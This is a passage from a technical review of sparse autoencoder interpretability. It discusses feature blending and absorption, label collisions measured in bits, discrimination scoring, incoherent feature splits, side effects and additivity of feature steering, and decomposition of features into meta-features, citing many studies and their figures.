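- Another method activates features on each input until their combined length is close to that of the activation vector. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this gives a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.
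- Adjusting L0 during training, to minimize the average cosine, worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.
- *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* avoids finding the exact value by adding the reconstruction errors at a low and a high L0. With 20 artificial concepts and a true L0 of about 5, a combination of 4 and 8 recovered every concept when the error at 8 had 20 times the weight. With equal weights, some blending remained.

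### Why curing absorption can make blending worse

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Unlike absorption, hedging changes a feature's encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, and it can occur when concepts are correlated even if they don't form a hierarchy. A wider dictionary usually has less hedging but more absorption.

Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, makes hedging worse because its smallest nested dictionaries are very narrow. Hedging adds part of "bird" to the encoder of an "animal" feature, while absorption subtracts it, so they tried to make the two cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. When the three specific concepts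 instead accompanied the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively, no single weight suited them all, and the best compromise left slight absorption for the rarest and slight hedging for the most common. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several but not all test scores.

The earlier post tried to remove the cause by switching from squared to unsquared error late in training. This removed the blending in the simplest toy models, but it failed when correlations were stronger and made no clear difference on a language model.

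Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging can't explain the family structure they found in dictionaries for Pythia-160M, because the features' encoder and decoder directions nearly agree, with a median cosine of 0.94. But they define hedging as a mismatch between those directions, whereas Chanin and colleagues describe it as moving both together. Under that description, we would expect a high cosine with or without hedging.

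### Labels made from firing patterns

An explainer that reads activating texts cannot detect this kind of blending, and neither can a detection test, because both use only information about when the feature fires. The strongest examples may even be misleading. The tilted "animal" feature is most active on birds, so an explainer given only its top texts would probably produce the label "bird", which covers a quarter of its firings. Examples from the whole range of activations would lead to "animal", which correctly describes when the feature fires but still leaves out what it adds.

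Labels based on the tokens a direction promotes could reveal a large positive part, for example if the "animal" feature also promoted words about wings and nests. Negative parts are harder to put into words. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative part of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. An explainer shown only French poems would never mention this, and a complete label might have to list thousands of such negative parts.

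Small amounts of a concept can also accumulate across features. In the five-concept example with positive correlation, four features each contain some of the fifth concept, so the reconstruction contains more of it when more of them are active, although none of their labels would include it. The labels could all correctly describe when their features fire and still together fail to describe the vector. This matters especially for steering, which uses a feature's direction regardless of its label.

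Conversely, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a feature's decoder direction can closely match a concept while the encoder almost never activates the feature for that concept, because stronger features take the available places. A label based on that direction would name the right concept but would not help predict when the feature fires.

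## When one label fits many features

A label can be true of its feature without identifying it. If a hundred features fire on plural nouns, "plural nouns" is a correct label for each of them and may score well on a detection test for each. But someone who knows only the label can't tell the hundred features apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

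### How far a label narrows the choice

Suppose that a dictionary has eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "boats", one has "cookery" and one has "legal disputes". Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The label "plural nouns" leaves four candidates, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, "boats" leaves 1 bit, and the other two labels leave none. The average over all eight features is

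4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 bits

so the labels supply 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58%. In general, if nₐ of the *N* features have the label *a*, the remaining uncertainty is

H = Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

McCann applied this formula to 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for the Sparse Feature Circuits project of Marks, Rager and colleagues. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. Knowing its label leaves 2.85 of those bits unresolved, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

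A few very common labels cause much of the problem. The 722 features have 235 labels, or about three features per label, but 129 of those labels belong to a single feature each. On average, though, a feature has a label that applies to more than 20 features. The label "plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 of the 2.85 bits.

### Collisions across and within dictionaries

These figures combine many dictionaries, with features from two models, many layers and four kinds of model component. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer. Marks and colleagues were studying circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The most common labels are nearly all about grammatical number or gender, so these features are probably more alike than a random sample would be.

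Someone who looks up a feature usually knows which dictionary it comes from, and this rules out every feature elsewhere. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites, meaning combinations of layer and component. If they were spread evenly, knowing the site would reduce the uncertainty from 6.7 bits to 2.5. That still leaves five or six candidates, and some labels repeat many times at a single site:

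| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

The ten "she" features are probably all in one dictionary, so combining dictionaries can't explain every collision. McCann reports separate results for the two models (the labels supply 62% of the possible information for Gemma and 81% for Pythia) but not for individual dictionaries. Results for each dictionary would be more useful to someone working with only one.

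The table also shows a weakness of counting identical labels. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" mean nearly the same thing but count as three different labels. But some features with the same label have notes that distinguish them. The notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and multiple languages. The average label is three words long, so some labels match because the experts left out details they knew.

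McCann's totals are also slightly inconsistent. The 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate McCann mentions leaves 746, not 722. The gap is too small to change the overall conclusion, but the exact percentages may be slightly wrong.

McCann expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often, but did not measure this. Such labels are usually longer, so two will seldom match word for word, but they can be just as general. He et al., who trained SAEExplainer to write labels, describe a feature whose default label was about third-person singular verbs. Their own label gives the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. The default label was wrong for this feature and could fit many others in a large dictionary, while their label would fit very few.

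Larger dictionaries need more specific labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow, because the features become sparser and narrower. For example, if a larger dictionary divides plural nouns among more features, the label "plural nouns" will fit more features.

### When a shared label does no harm

A person who reads an activation starts with a feature and looks up its label, which has to be true but doesn't have to be unique. Ten features labelled "she" cause little trouble if they differ only in ways that don't matter for the task. The same is true when a model represents one concept in several layers, which McCann mentions as a possible case of "benign" collision. A shared label causes problems when it omits a difference that matters, for example when one "toxic text" feature responds to the current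 token and another to the previous one.

A person who wants to steer or monitor a model usually starts with a description and looks for a matching feature, so it matters more to them when several features share a label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but found features on similar themes hard to tell apart. They point out that training does not limit how similar two features can be, so two features may each be interpretable without being clearly distinct. Steering was also sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, so two features with the same label may not be interchangeable.

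The number of similar features someone has to find depends on the goal. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes groups of features that seem to fire on similar inputs. Strengthening one of them was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required setting more than one to negative values. Monitoring can also require several features, because a program that watches only one of ten "she" features may miss the cases on which the other nine fire.

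### Discrimination scoring

McCann proposes a test of whether a label separates its feature *f* from similar ones:

1. Record which texts activate each feature, and choose the *k* features with the highest Jaccard similarity to *f*.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw *m* pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates *f* but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not *f*.
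3. Give a judge the label of *f* and ask how likely *f* is to fire on each text.
4. Calculate how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates *f*, and average this over the neighbours.

McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, or 32 pairs per feature. Suppose that *f* fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour fires on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should bring it close to 1. (The formula treats a tie as a failure, so a judge who gave both texts the same probability would score 0. Counting ties as half would correct this.)

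An alternative that needs no further judging is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. However, this penalizes harmless sharing as much as harmful sharing, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

McCann proves that detection cannot reveal a collision between two features that fire on exactly the same test texts. If the features also have the same label, their detection scores must be equal. Discrimination scoring can't help with such a pair either, because none of these texts activates one feature without the other. It is useful for features that overlap only partly, but McCann did not run it on real labels.

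The choice of neighbours also matters. Jaccard similarity finds features that often fire together, so it tends to leave out pairs that exclude each other. An "animal" feature that never fires on birds may have a similarity of zero to the "bird" feature. Yet testing the "animal" label on a text about a robin would show that the label is too broad.

Comparing the features' directions can find such pairs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire in proportion, even when the reconstruction is perfect. The first case can arise, for example, if a dictionary assigns half of one feature's tokens to a copy of it. The proof doesn't show that these cases are common, but a test that compares only directions or only firing could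 miss the feature most easily confused with *f*.

### Tests with neighbouring features

In a 2024 test, EleutherAI took the counterexamples for each feature from the texts that most strongly activated its ten nearest neighbours, the features with the most similar directions. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. It rose again when the counterexamples came from less similar features.

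Some of these counterexamples may have activated the feature itself, but the effect of this error is easy to estimate. Suppose that the judge is right about 80% of both kinds of text, and that a share *c* of the supposed non-activating examples actually activate the feature. The measured balanced accuracy is then

0.8 − 0.3c

which reaches 0.5 only if *c* is 1. The error could therefore explain the whole drop only if nearly every such example activated the feature. Most of them might do so for near-duplicates, but it is more likely that many labels were also too broad. McCann's test avoids the problem by requiring that exactly one of the two features fires on each text.

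Goodfire obtained a better result with a different test. For each label, it found the ten others closest in meaning, then gave a language model the label and four texts, only one of which activated the feature. After ten rounds per feature, Goodfire concluded that its labels could distinguish even similar features. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless cite Goodfire's post, together with EleutherAI's, as evidence that a significant fraction of labels cannot.

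Choosing the right text from four is easier than accepting or rejecting each text separately, because a label that partly fits all four may still fit the right one best. Features with similar labels may also have quite different directions. Goodfire's result is therefore compatible with EleutherAI's, and neither gives a general rate of failure.

Ma and colleagues chose their close negatives by how similar the sentences were, without reference to particular neighbouring features, so these negatives don't show which other feature a broad label also fits.

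A test without labels can help show why labels fail to distinguish features. In August 2024, Anthropic described one for clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. A judge sees the examples that most strongly activate each of two features, then decides which feature a new text activates. If the judge succeeds with the examples but fails with the labels, better labels should help. If the judge fails with both, the features may not differ in any way that a person could easily describe. However, when Anthropic used this test to compare types of dictionary, it drew the pairs at random, and most random pairs are easy to tell apart.

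### Splits without a conceptual boundary

Sometimes two features divide a concept in a way that no other concept explains. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this incoherent splitting in *DECODE*. In their hypothetical example, two features fire on different sets of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the sets. Each feature looks like a "mathematics" feature by itself, and we could only distinguish them by listing the words each one fires on.

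DECODE is a visual tool that helps experts find such failures in three stages. In the first, the experts compare pairs of features with similar directions and look for incoherent splits. In the second, they check whether the labels of the remaining features fit the activating texts. In the third, they decide whether a poor label missed a pattern of wording or context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A classifier trained on these judgments extends them to features the experts haven't inspected.

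Kim and colleagues tested the tool on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 features. One expert noticed that feature 13,143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13,256 fired only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each label matched its own feature's examples, so the problem appeared only when the expert read the two sets side by side. This looks much like absorption, since "state" is a clear category and only the other feature has an odd exception. It is less severe than the imagined mathematical pair, because a short label can describe each feature accurately.

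Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool and made 138 to 168 judgments by hand. Including the classifier's additions, they found incoherent splitting in 57, 18 and 42 features, or at most 0.35% of the dictionary. They put 43% to 46% of the features in the category with no coherent pattern and judged 45% to 51% to be well explained.

The true number of incoherent splits is probably higher than 57. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of the team had labelled with help from a language model. Each expert's results included only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in this set. If 57 were 23% of the total, there would be about 250 such features, or 1.5% of the dictionary. This estimate is rough because the reference set was not a random sample.

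The first stage could also miss some pairs. By default, it skips features whose directions have a cosine similarity below 0.40 with every other feature. The "short" feature that absorbed "starts with S" pointed only slightly towards that concept, so a pair like this could easily fall below the threshold. Wider dictionaries may also have more incoherent splits, since absorption increases with width.

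The experts' own judgments were more reliable than the totals. Their F1 score against the reference set, averaged over the five categories, was 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the judgments that the classifier added. The classifier also accounted for 31 of the 57 incoherent splits in the largest count.

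## Whether features have independent effects

People often treat a feature's label as a prediction about what will happen if they change the feature. If the label is "science", they expect a higher activation to make the model write about science without changing its tone or grammar. Training doesn't ensure this, because the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Most explainers also write labels from the texts that activate a feature, without changing the feature.

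### Side effects in early steering experiments

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) checked such predictions for 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features whose labels concerned social bias and politics. The researchers steered one feature at a time and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Steering factors between −5 and 5 hardly lowered its general knowledge scores, but some features still changed answers on subjects their labels did not mention. Moving the feature "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

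The anti-abortion feature did not appear to fire on texts about immigration, so someone reading its activating examples would not have predicted this effect. The cause may lie in the model rather than the feature. The two opinions probably often occur together in the model's training data, so a model that expresses one may go on to express the other. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that prompts on these topics had side effects comparable to those of steering, which fits this explanation.

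Other side effects have little to do with the label. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, made it refuse safe requests more often and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated feature lowered performance by a similar amount, so much of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations, whichever feature is steered. Goyal and Daumé likewise separate general damage, to fluency and unrelated abilities, from changes in behaviour closely related to the target. A better label could help people predict the related changes, but not the general damage.

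### Selectivity, independence and disjointness

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, distinguish three properties:

- A feature is selective if changing it moves only its own concept.
- A concept is independent if only its own feature moves it.
- Two features are disjoint if changing both has the same effect as adding up their separate effects.

This table shows the effects of two features in three invented models:

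| Model | "Science" feature alone | "Positive tone" feature alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | science +4 | positive +4 | science +4, positive +4 |
| B | science +4, positive +2 | positive +4 | science +4, positive +6 |
| C | science +4 | positive +4 | science +4, positive +1 |

Model A has all three properties. In model B, the "positive tone" feature is selective, but the "science" feature is not, because it also makes the text more positive. Science is an independent concept, but positive tone is not, because both features change it. The effects still add, since 2 + 4 = 6. In model C, testing one feature at a time would show perfect selectivity and independence, but the features interfere when they are changed together.

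Disjointness resembles independent additivity but concerns effects rather than explanations. The name is slightly misleading, because both features in model B move the same concept and still count as disjoint. Model B is easier to label than model C. One could relabel model B's first feature "science, with a somewhat positive tone", and that label would hold whether or not the other feature changed. Model C would need a note about the two features together.

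### An experiment with four known concepts

To measure these properties, Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also set the correlation between positive sentiment and science by making positive sentiment more common in the science sentences. They then trained several types of dictionary on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

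Before steering anything, they tested how well the features tracked the concepts. Their entropy-based disentanglement score is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Their completeness score applies the same measure to each concept, and is 1 if a single feature carries all the information about it. Every type of dictionary scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness, so most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers generally improved little after about ten features, though those using ReLU dictionaries were still improving at 50.

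These results suggest that a label such as "past tense" would be accurate for a single feature, even if many others deserved it too. Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective as well. For each value of each concept, they took the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its maximum activation. A classifier on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) The scores are

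selectivity = |effect on its own value| / Σ |effects on values of other concepts|

independence = |effect of its own feature| / Σ |effects of features for other concepts|

The table gives the averages at two correlations between science and positive sentiment. A shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activation vectors instead of from single vectors.

| Dictionary | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
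|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined, and scores can be higher. The other three concepts have seven to nine values between them, so if each value counts separately, a feature that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average side effect is about 40% of the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about 15%. The ReLU features are clearly unselective, but the TopK features in Pythia are much more selective. Some individual features scored higher still, up to 1.29.

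Features may have low selectivity because they blend correlated concepts. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently lower selectivity, but this is weak evidence against blending, because only one pair of concepts was correlated and the scores are averages over all the concepts.

Mueller and colleagues then steered pairs of features, separately and together, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. They compared the change in the log-odds of science and of positive sentiment from steering both features together with the sum of the changes from steering each alone. The sum accounted for 98% to 100% of the variance in the joint change in both models, for all three types of dictionary and at both correlations. The features were unselective but almost perfectly disjoint, as in model B.

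### How effects can add up without being selective

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation that helps to explain this combination. For a small change, the rest of the model behaves roughly like a fixed matrix *J*. Adding a feature's direction *d* with strength α then changes the output by αJd, and for any two directions

J(d₁ + d₂) = Jd₁ + Jd₂

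So the effects of features add whenever the rest of the model is close to linear, whichever directions the dictionary contains. How selective a feature's effect is depends on which concepts Jd₁ affects, and the equation does not restrict these.

For example, suppose the activation vector has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the later layers compute science as *x* and positive tone as 0.5*x* + *y*. Steering the "science" feature adds (4, 0), which raises science by 4 and positive tone by 2. Steering the "positive tone" feature adds (0, 4), which raises positive tone by 4 and leaves science unchanged. Steering both adds (4, 4), which raises science by 4 and positive tone by 6. These are the effects in model B, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Making features more perpendicular would therefore not be enough to make steering selective.

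Effects still added at five times the maximum activation, which is more surprising because a linear approximation could easily fail there. If the calculation pooled all five strengths, the largest changes would dominate the result and could hide small interactions.

### Objections to the experiment

The selectivity scores all come from a strength of 5, which is far outside the range of ordinary text. Steering can go wrong abruptly. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature about the health effects of coffee worked well at a factor of 5, had unexpected effects at 6 and broke the output at 8. If effects grew in proportion to strength, the selectivity ratio would be the same at 0.5 as at 5. The additivity test doesn't establish that they do, because two features can have additive effects even if each feature's effect levels off or changes direction as strength increases.

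The measurements also come from a classifier rather than from the model's writing. On ordinary sentences, the classifier's output for each concept predicted that concept accurately and the others only at chance. This is weaker evidence that it works on steered activations, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A few samples of the model's text are consistent with the classifier's results. With a dictionary trained on uncorrelated concepts, steering the science feature turned a story beginning "Once upon a time" into one about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With a dictionary trained on science sentences that were always positive, steering the science feature also made the girl brave.

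A real change in log-odds may not be visible in the text. If a concept has a probability of 0.1%, raising its log-odds by 1 increases the probability to only 0.27%. This may help explain why *SAE++* (2026) found few side effects in a model that writes image captions. In 0.3% to 0.5% of cases, inserting or suppressing a concept changed a judge's verdict on whether an unrelated concept was present, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for a random baseline. The 20 unrelated concepts were rare in the captions, so the test could detect only some kinds of side effect.

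Four concepts and one grammar are too few to establish how common unselective features are in general. Mueller and colleagues present their work as a study of when and why steering fails, and leave how often it fails to larger benchmarks.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Another possible explanation is that the experiment steered the wrong features. It chose the ones that best detected each concept in the input, and a different set may control the concept in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features. They start with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, found in the same way as for output-based labels, and calculate two scores:

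- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score measures how much the best-ranked of the 20 gains when the feature is strongly active. Each token's probability *p* is multiplied by 1 − r/V, where *r* is its rank and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and the score is the increase in this product after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

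A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82 for variants of "primary", but an output score close to zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as it might after the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes variants of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

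The "primary" example suggests reading labels more carefully, because raising the activation of a feature that detects a word may make the model behave as though that word had just occurred, rather than write it. Some features that scored high on both measures had the same effect. Steering a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and steering one for "mission" produced "statement".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the middle layers, perhaps partly because a list of tokens can't express every meaning.

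Selecting features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, where SAE steering had done badly, Arad and colleagues used this selection to score 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 0.47 at another, compared with published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their own runs without the selection scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the selection itself multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and methods, that activation statistics alone were a poor way to choose features for steering.

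A feature that detects something sometimes also controls the model's response to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images to add red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and identified the features that responded most. Those that became more active also tended to increase braking when the researchers steered them directly. A driving model has far fewer possible outputs than a language model, which may make such matches more likely.

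The distinction between input and output features doesn't explain the low selectivity, however. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with the features that contributed most to the final classifier's score. Steering these features had much larger effects, but a feature that strongly controls its own concept can still affect other concepts. Selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower, and the effects of steering pairs of features were still additive.

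### The same feature in different contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoided extreme activations by removing features instead of strengthening them. They set features that were already active in Gemma 2 2B to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then compared the direction of this change across contexts. Only a few features changed the scores in a consistent direction, whether the dictionary used ReLU, TopK or Matryoshka training.

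Features that helped the model recall which country a city is in had more orderly effects, though these usually varied along several directions. Features that were active during copying and rule-following had scattered effects. A copying feature should have scattered effects, because removing it should lower the score of whichever word the prompt requires the model to repeat, which may be "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. "Promotes the word 'enlarged'" would therefore be a bad label for such a feature, but "copies what followed the earlier occurrence" could be accurate in every context.

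These features did affect the model's performance. Removing nine of them together in the TopK dictionary cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

The result also limits what the additivity experiment can show. If the effects of all features added up everywhere, removing a given feature would always change the output in the same direction. But two steered features can have additive effects within one sentence even if each has a different effect in another sentence.

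### Stronger steering and larger sets

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a case where testing features one at a time was misleading. Three features of a small Qwen model were labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. Subtracting any one of them did not damage answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting all three at the same strength often preserved the answer's layout but replaced its content with meaningless codes.

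The joint change was nearly twice as large as each single change, so size could be part of the explanation. But by a strict test, the codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers after the joint change, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes of about the same size and none of 360 after changes to five other sets of three features. Those other sets caused different kinds of damage, and often more damage. All of these changes were extreme, since they were longer than the average activation vector in the model's own answers.

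This need not contradict Mueller and colleagues, because they measured log-odds, not whether the text still made sense. Suppose that each of three features shifts some internal quantity by 2, and that the text stops making sense when the total shift exceeds 5. One feature alone would do no visible damage, but all three together would make the text incoherent, even though their shifts simply add up to 6.

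Steering strength can also change the kind of effect a feature has. Amplifying the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4% and produced a contemplative tone, though most of these answers were repetitive. Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma lowered the share with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and made every answer speak as "we", but the text was otherwise as coherent as before. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. This is not evidence that such switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change the Qwen model's style already makes its text repetitive.

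Steering with more features can weaken the intended effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found single features that steered a model better than the whole set of features chosen for the task. The paper attributes this to neglected interactions between features. But it could also happen if the effects were purely additive and some features in the set worked against the intended effect.

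### Predicting side effects before steering

A feature's label could include a warning about the side effects of steering it if those effects are predictable. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed features in a later layer. Statistics available before steering, such as how crowded the surrounding directions were and which features usually fired together, predicted both better than firing frequency or activation strength alone. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that crowding also partly predicts how much steering a feature needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude.

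In Duan's tests, crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia-70M the range of tokens that a feature directly promotes best predicted disturbance to other features. Choosing features with good predicted scores made steering both more consistent and less disruptive only in GPT-2 Small. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced disturbance to other features but did not make the effects more consistent.

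## Whether the single feature is the right thing to label

A single feature may be the wrong thing to label, even if the label is accurate. The feature may be a combination of simpler parts, in which case its label describes only the whole. A concept may also be spread over several features, so that no label for one of them can express it. In either case, it might be better to label something other than single features.

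### Breaking up the Einstein feature

Early work on sparse autoencoders raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would list a model's basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features can be divided further). To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first.

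The first dictionary, for GPT-2, has 49,152 features, each with a direction given by a vector of 768 numbers. The second has 2,304 features, called meta-features, and rebuilds each of those directions from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby includes sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The direction for the Android operating system includes mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

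The meta-features account for 55% of the variance in the directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would account for only about 5%, so the features do share parts. But almost half of the variance is left over, so "Einstein" is more than the sum of "famous", "German" and "scientist". GPT-4o mini was also given the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked to pick the feature's own label from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong labels came from random features, so knowing the general subject was often enough to pick the right one.

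"Albert Einstein" is still as good a description of when the feature fires, but it is a less complete description of what the feature adds to the model's state. Steering with this direction also adds some "Germany" and some "starts with E", much as the feature for "short" carried part of "starts with S". Some of the parts may only be associations. Being an operating system is part of what Android is, but Californian cities probably appear because technology companies are based in them.

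Leask and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries are complete by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature adds something the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered it. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, the feature for the phrase "make sure" had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768 features, and neither did 656 others. Other features in larger dictionaries resembled several features of a smaller one at once. Leask and colleagues attribute these features to the sparsity penalty, which favours combined features such as "blue square". They conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several.

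### Training against decomposition

If a second dictionary can detect features made of shared parts, it can also help to prevent them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two dictionaries together and penalizes the first whenever the second can easily rebuild its directions. For a feature with direction dᵢ, which the second dictionary rebuilds as d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

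The penalty is close to 1 if the rebuilt direction is accurate and close to 0 if it is far off. The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. Training alternates between ten steps for the first dictionary and five for the second, which keeps learning whatever shared parts remain.

The main test used 20,480 features for one layer of GPT-2 Large:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
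|---|---|---|
| Average size of the phi coefficient between features | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Average fuzzing score of the labels, from −1 to 1 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.097 | about 0.106 |
| Increase in the model's own loss when it runs on the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Co-activation fell by 7.5% and label scores rose by 7.6%, while the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The improvement in labels was slight for a typical feature. When Levinson matched each new feature with its nearest counterpart in the ordinary dictionary, the new feature had the higher score in only 51.6% of pairs. The fall in co-activation may also be smaller than 7.5%, because four other ordinary dictionaries had an average phi coefficient of 0.00215, and compared with that average the reduction would be only about 2%. A stronger penalty increased co-activation.

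For example, the ordinary dictionary had one feature for the word "too", with a fuzzing score of 0.727. The new dictionary had one feature for "too" meaning "excessively", as in "too hot" (0.681), and another for "too" meaning "also", as in "me too" (0.174). Three features similarly replaced a feature for "let" that had scored 0.641, and only one of them scored as well as the original. The new features are more specific, but their labels did not predict them better. On Gemma 2 9B, the same settings raised label scores by 8.6%, but the effects on co-activation were small and mixed, and Levinson regards the results for this model as only suggestive.

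"Too" and "Einstein" are also different kinds of non-atomic feature. The old "too" feature stood for one sense or the other, so a full label would have to list both and leave the reader to choose between them. Whenever the "Einstein" feature fires, "scientist", "German" and "famous person" all apply. Its short label is convenient for the reader, and Levinson accepts that such a feature may be worth keeping.

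### Whether features recur between training runs

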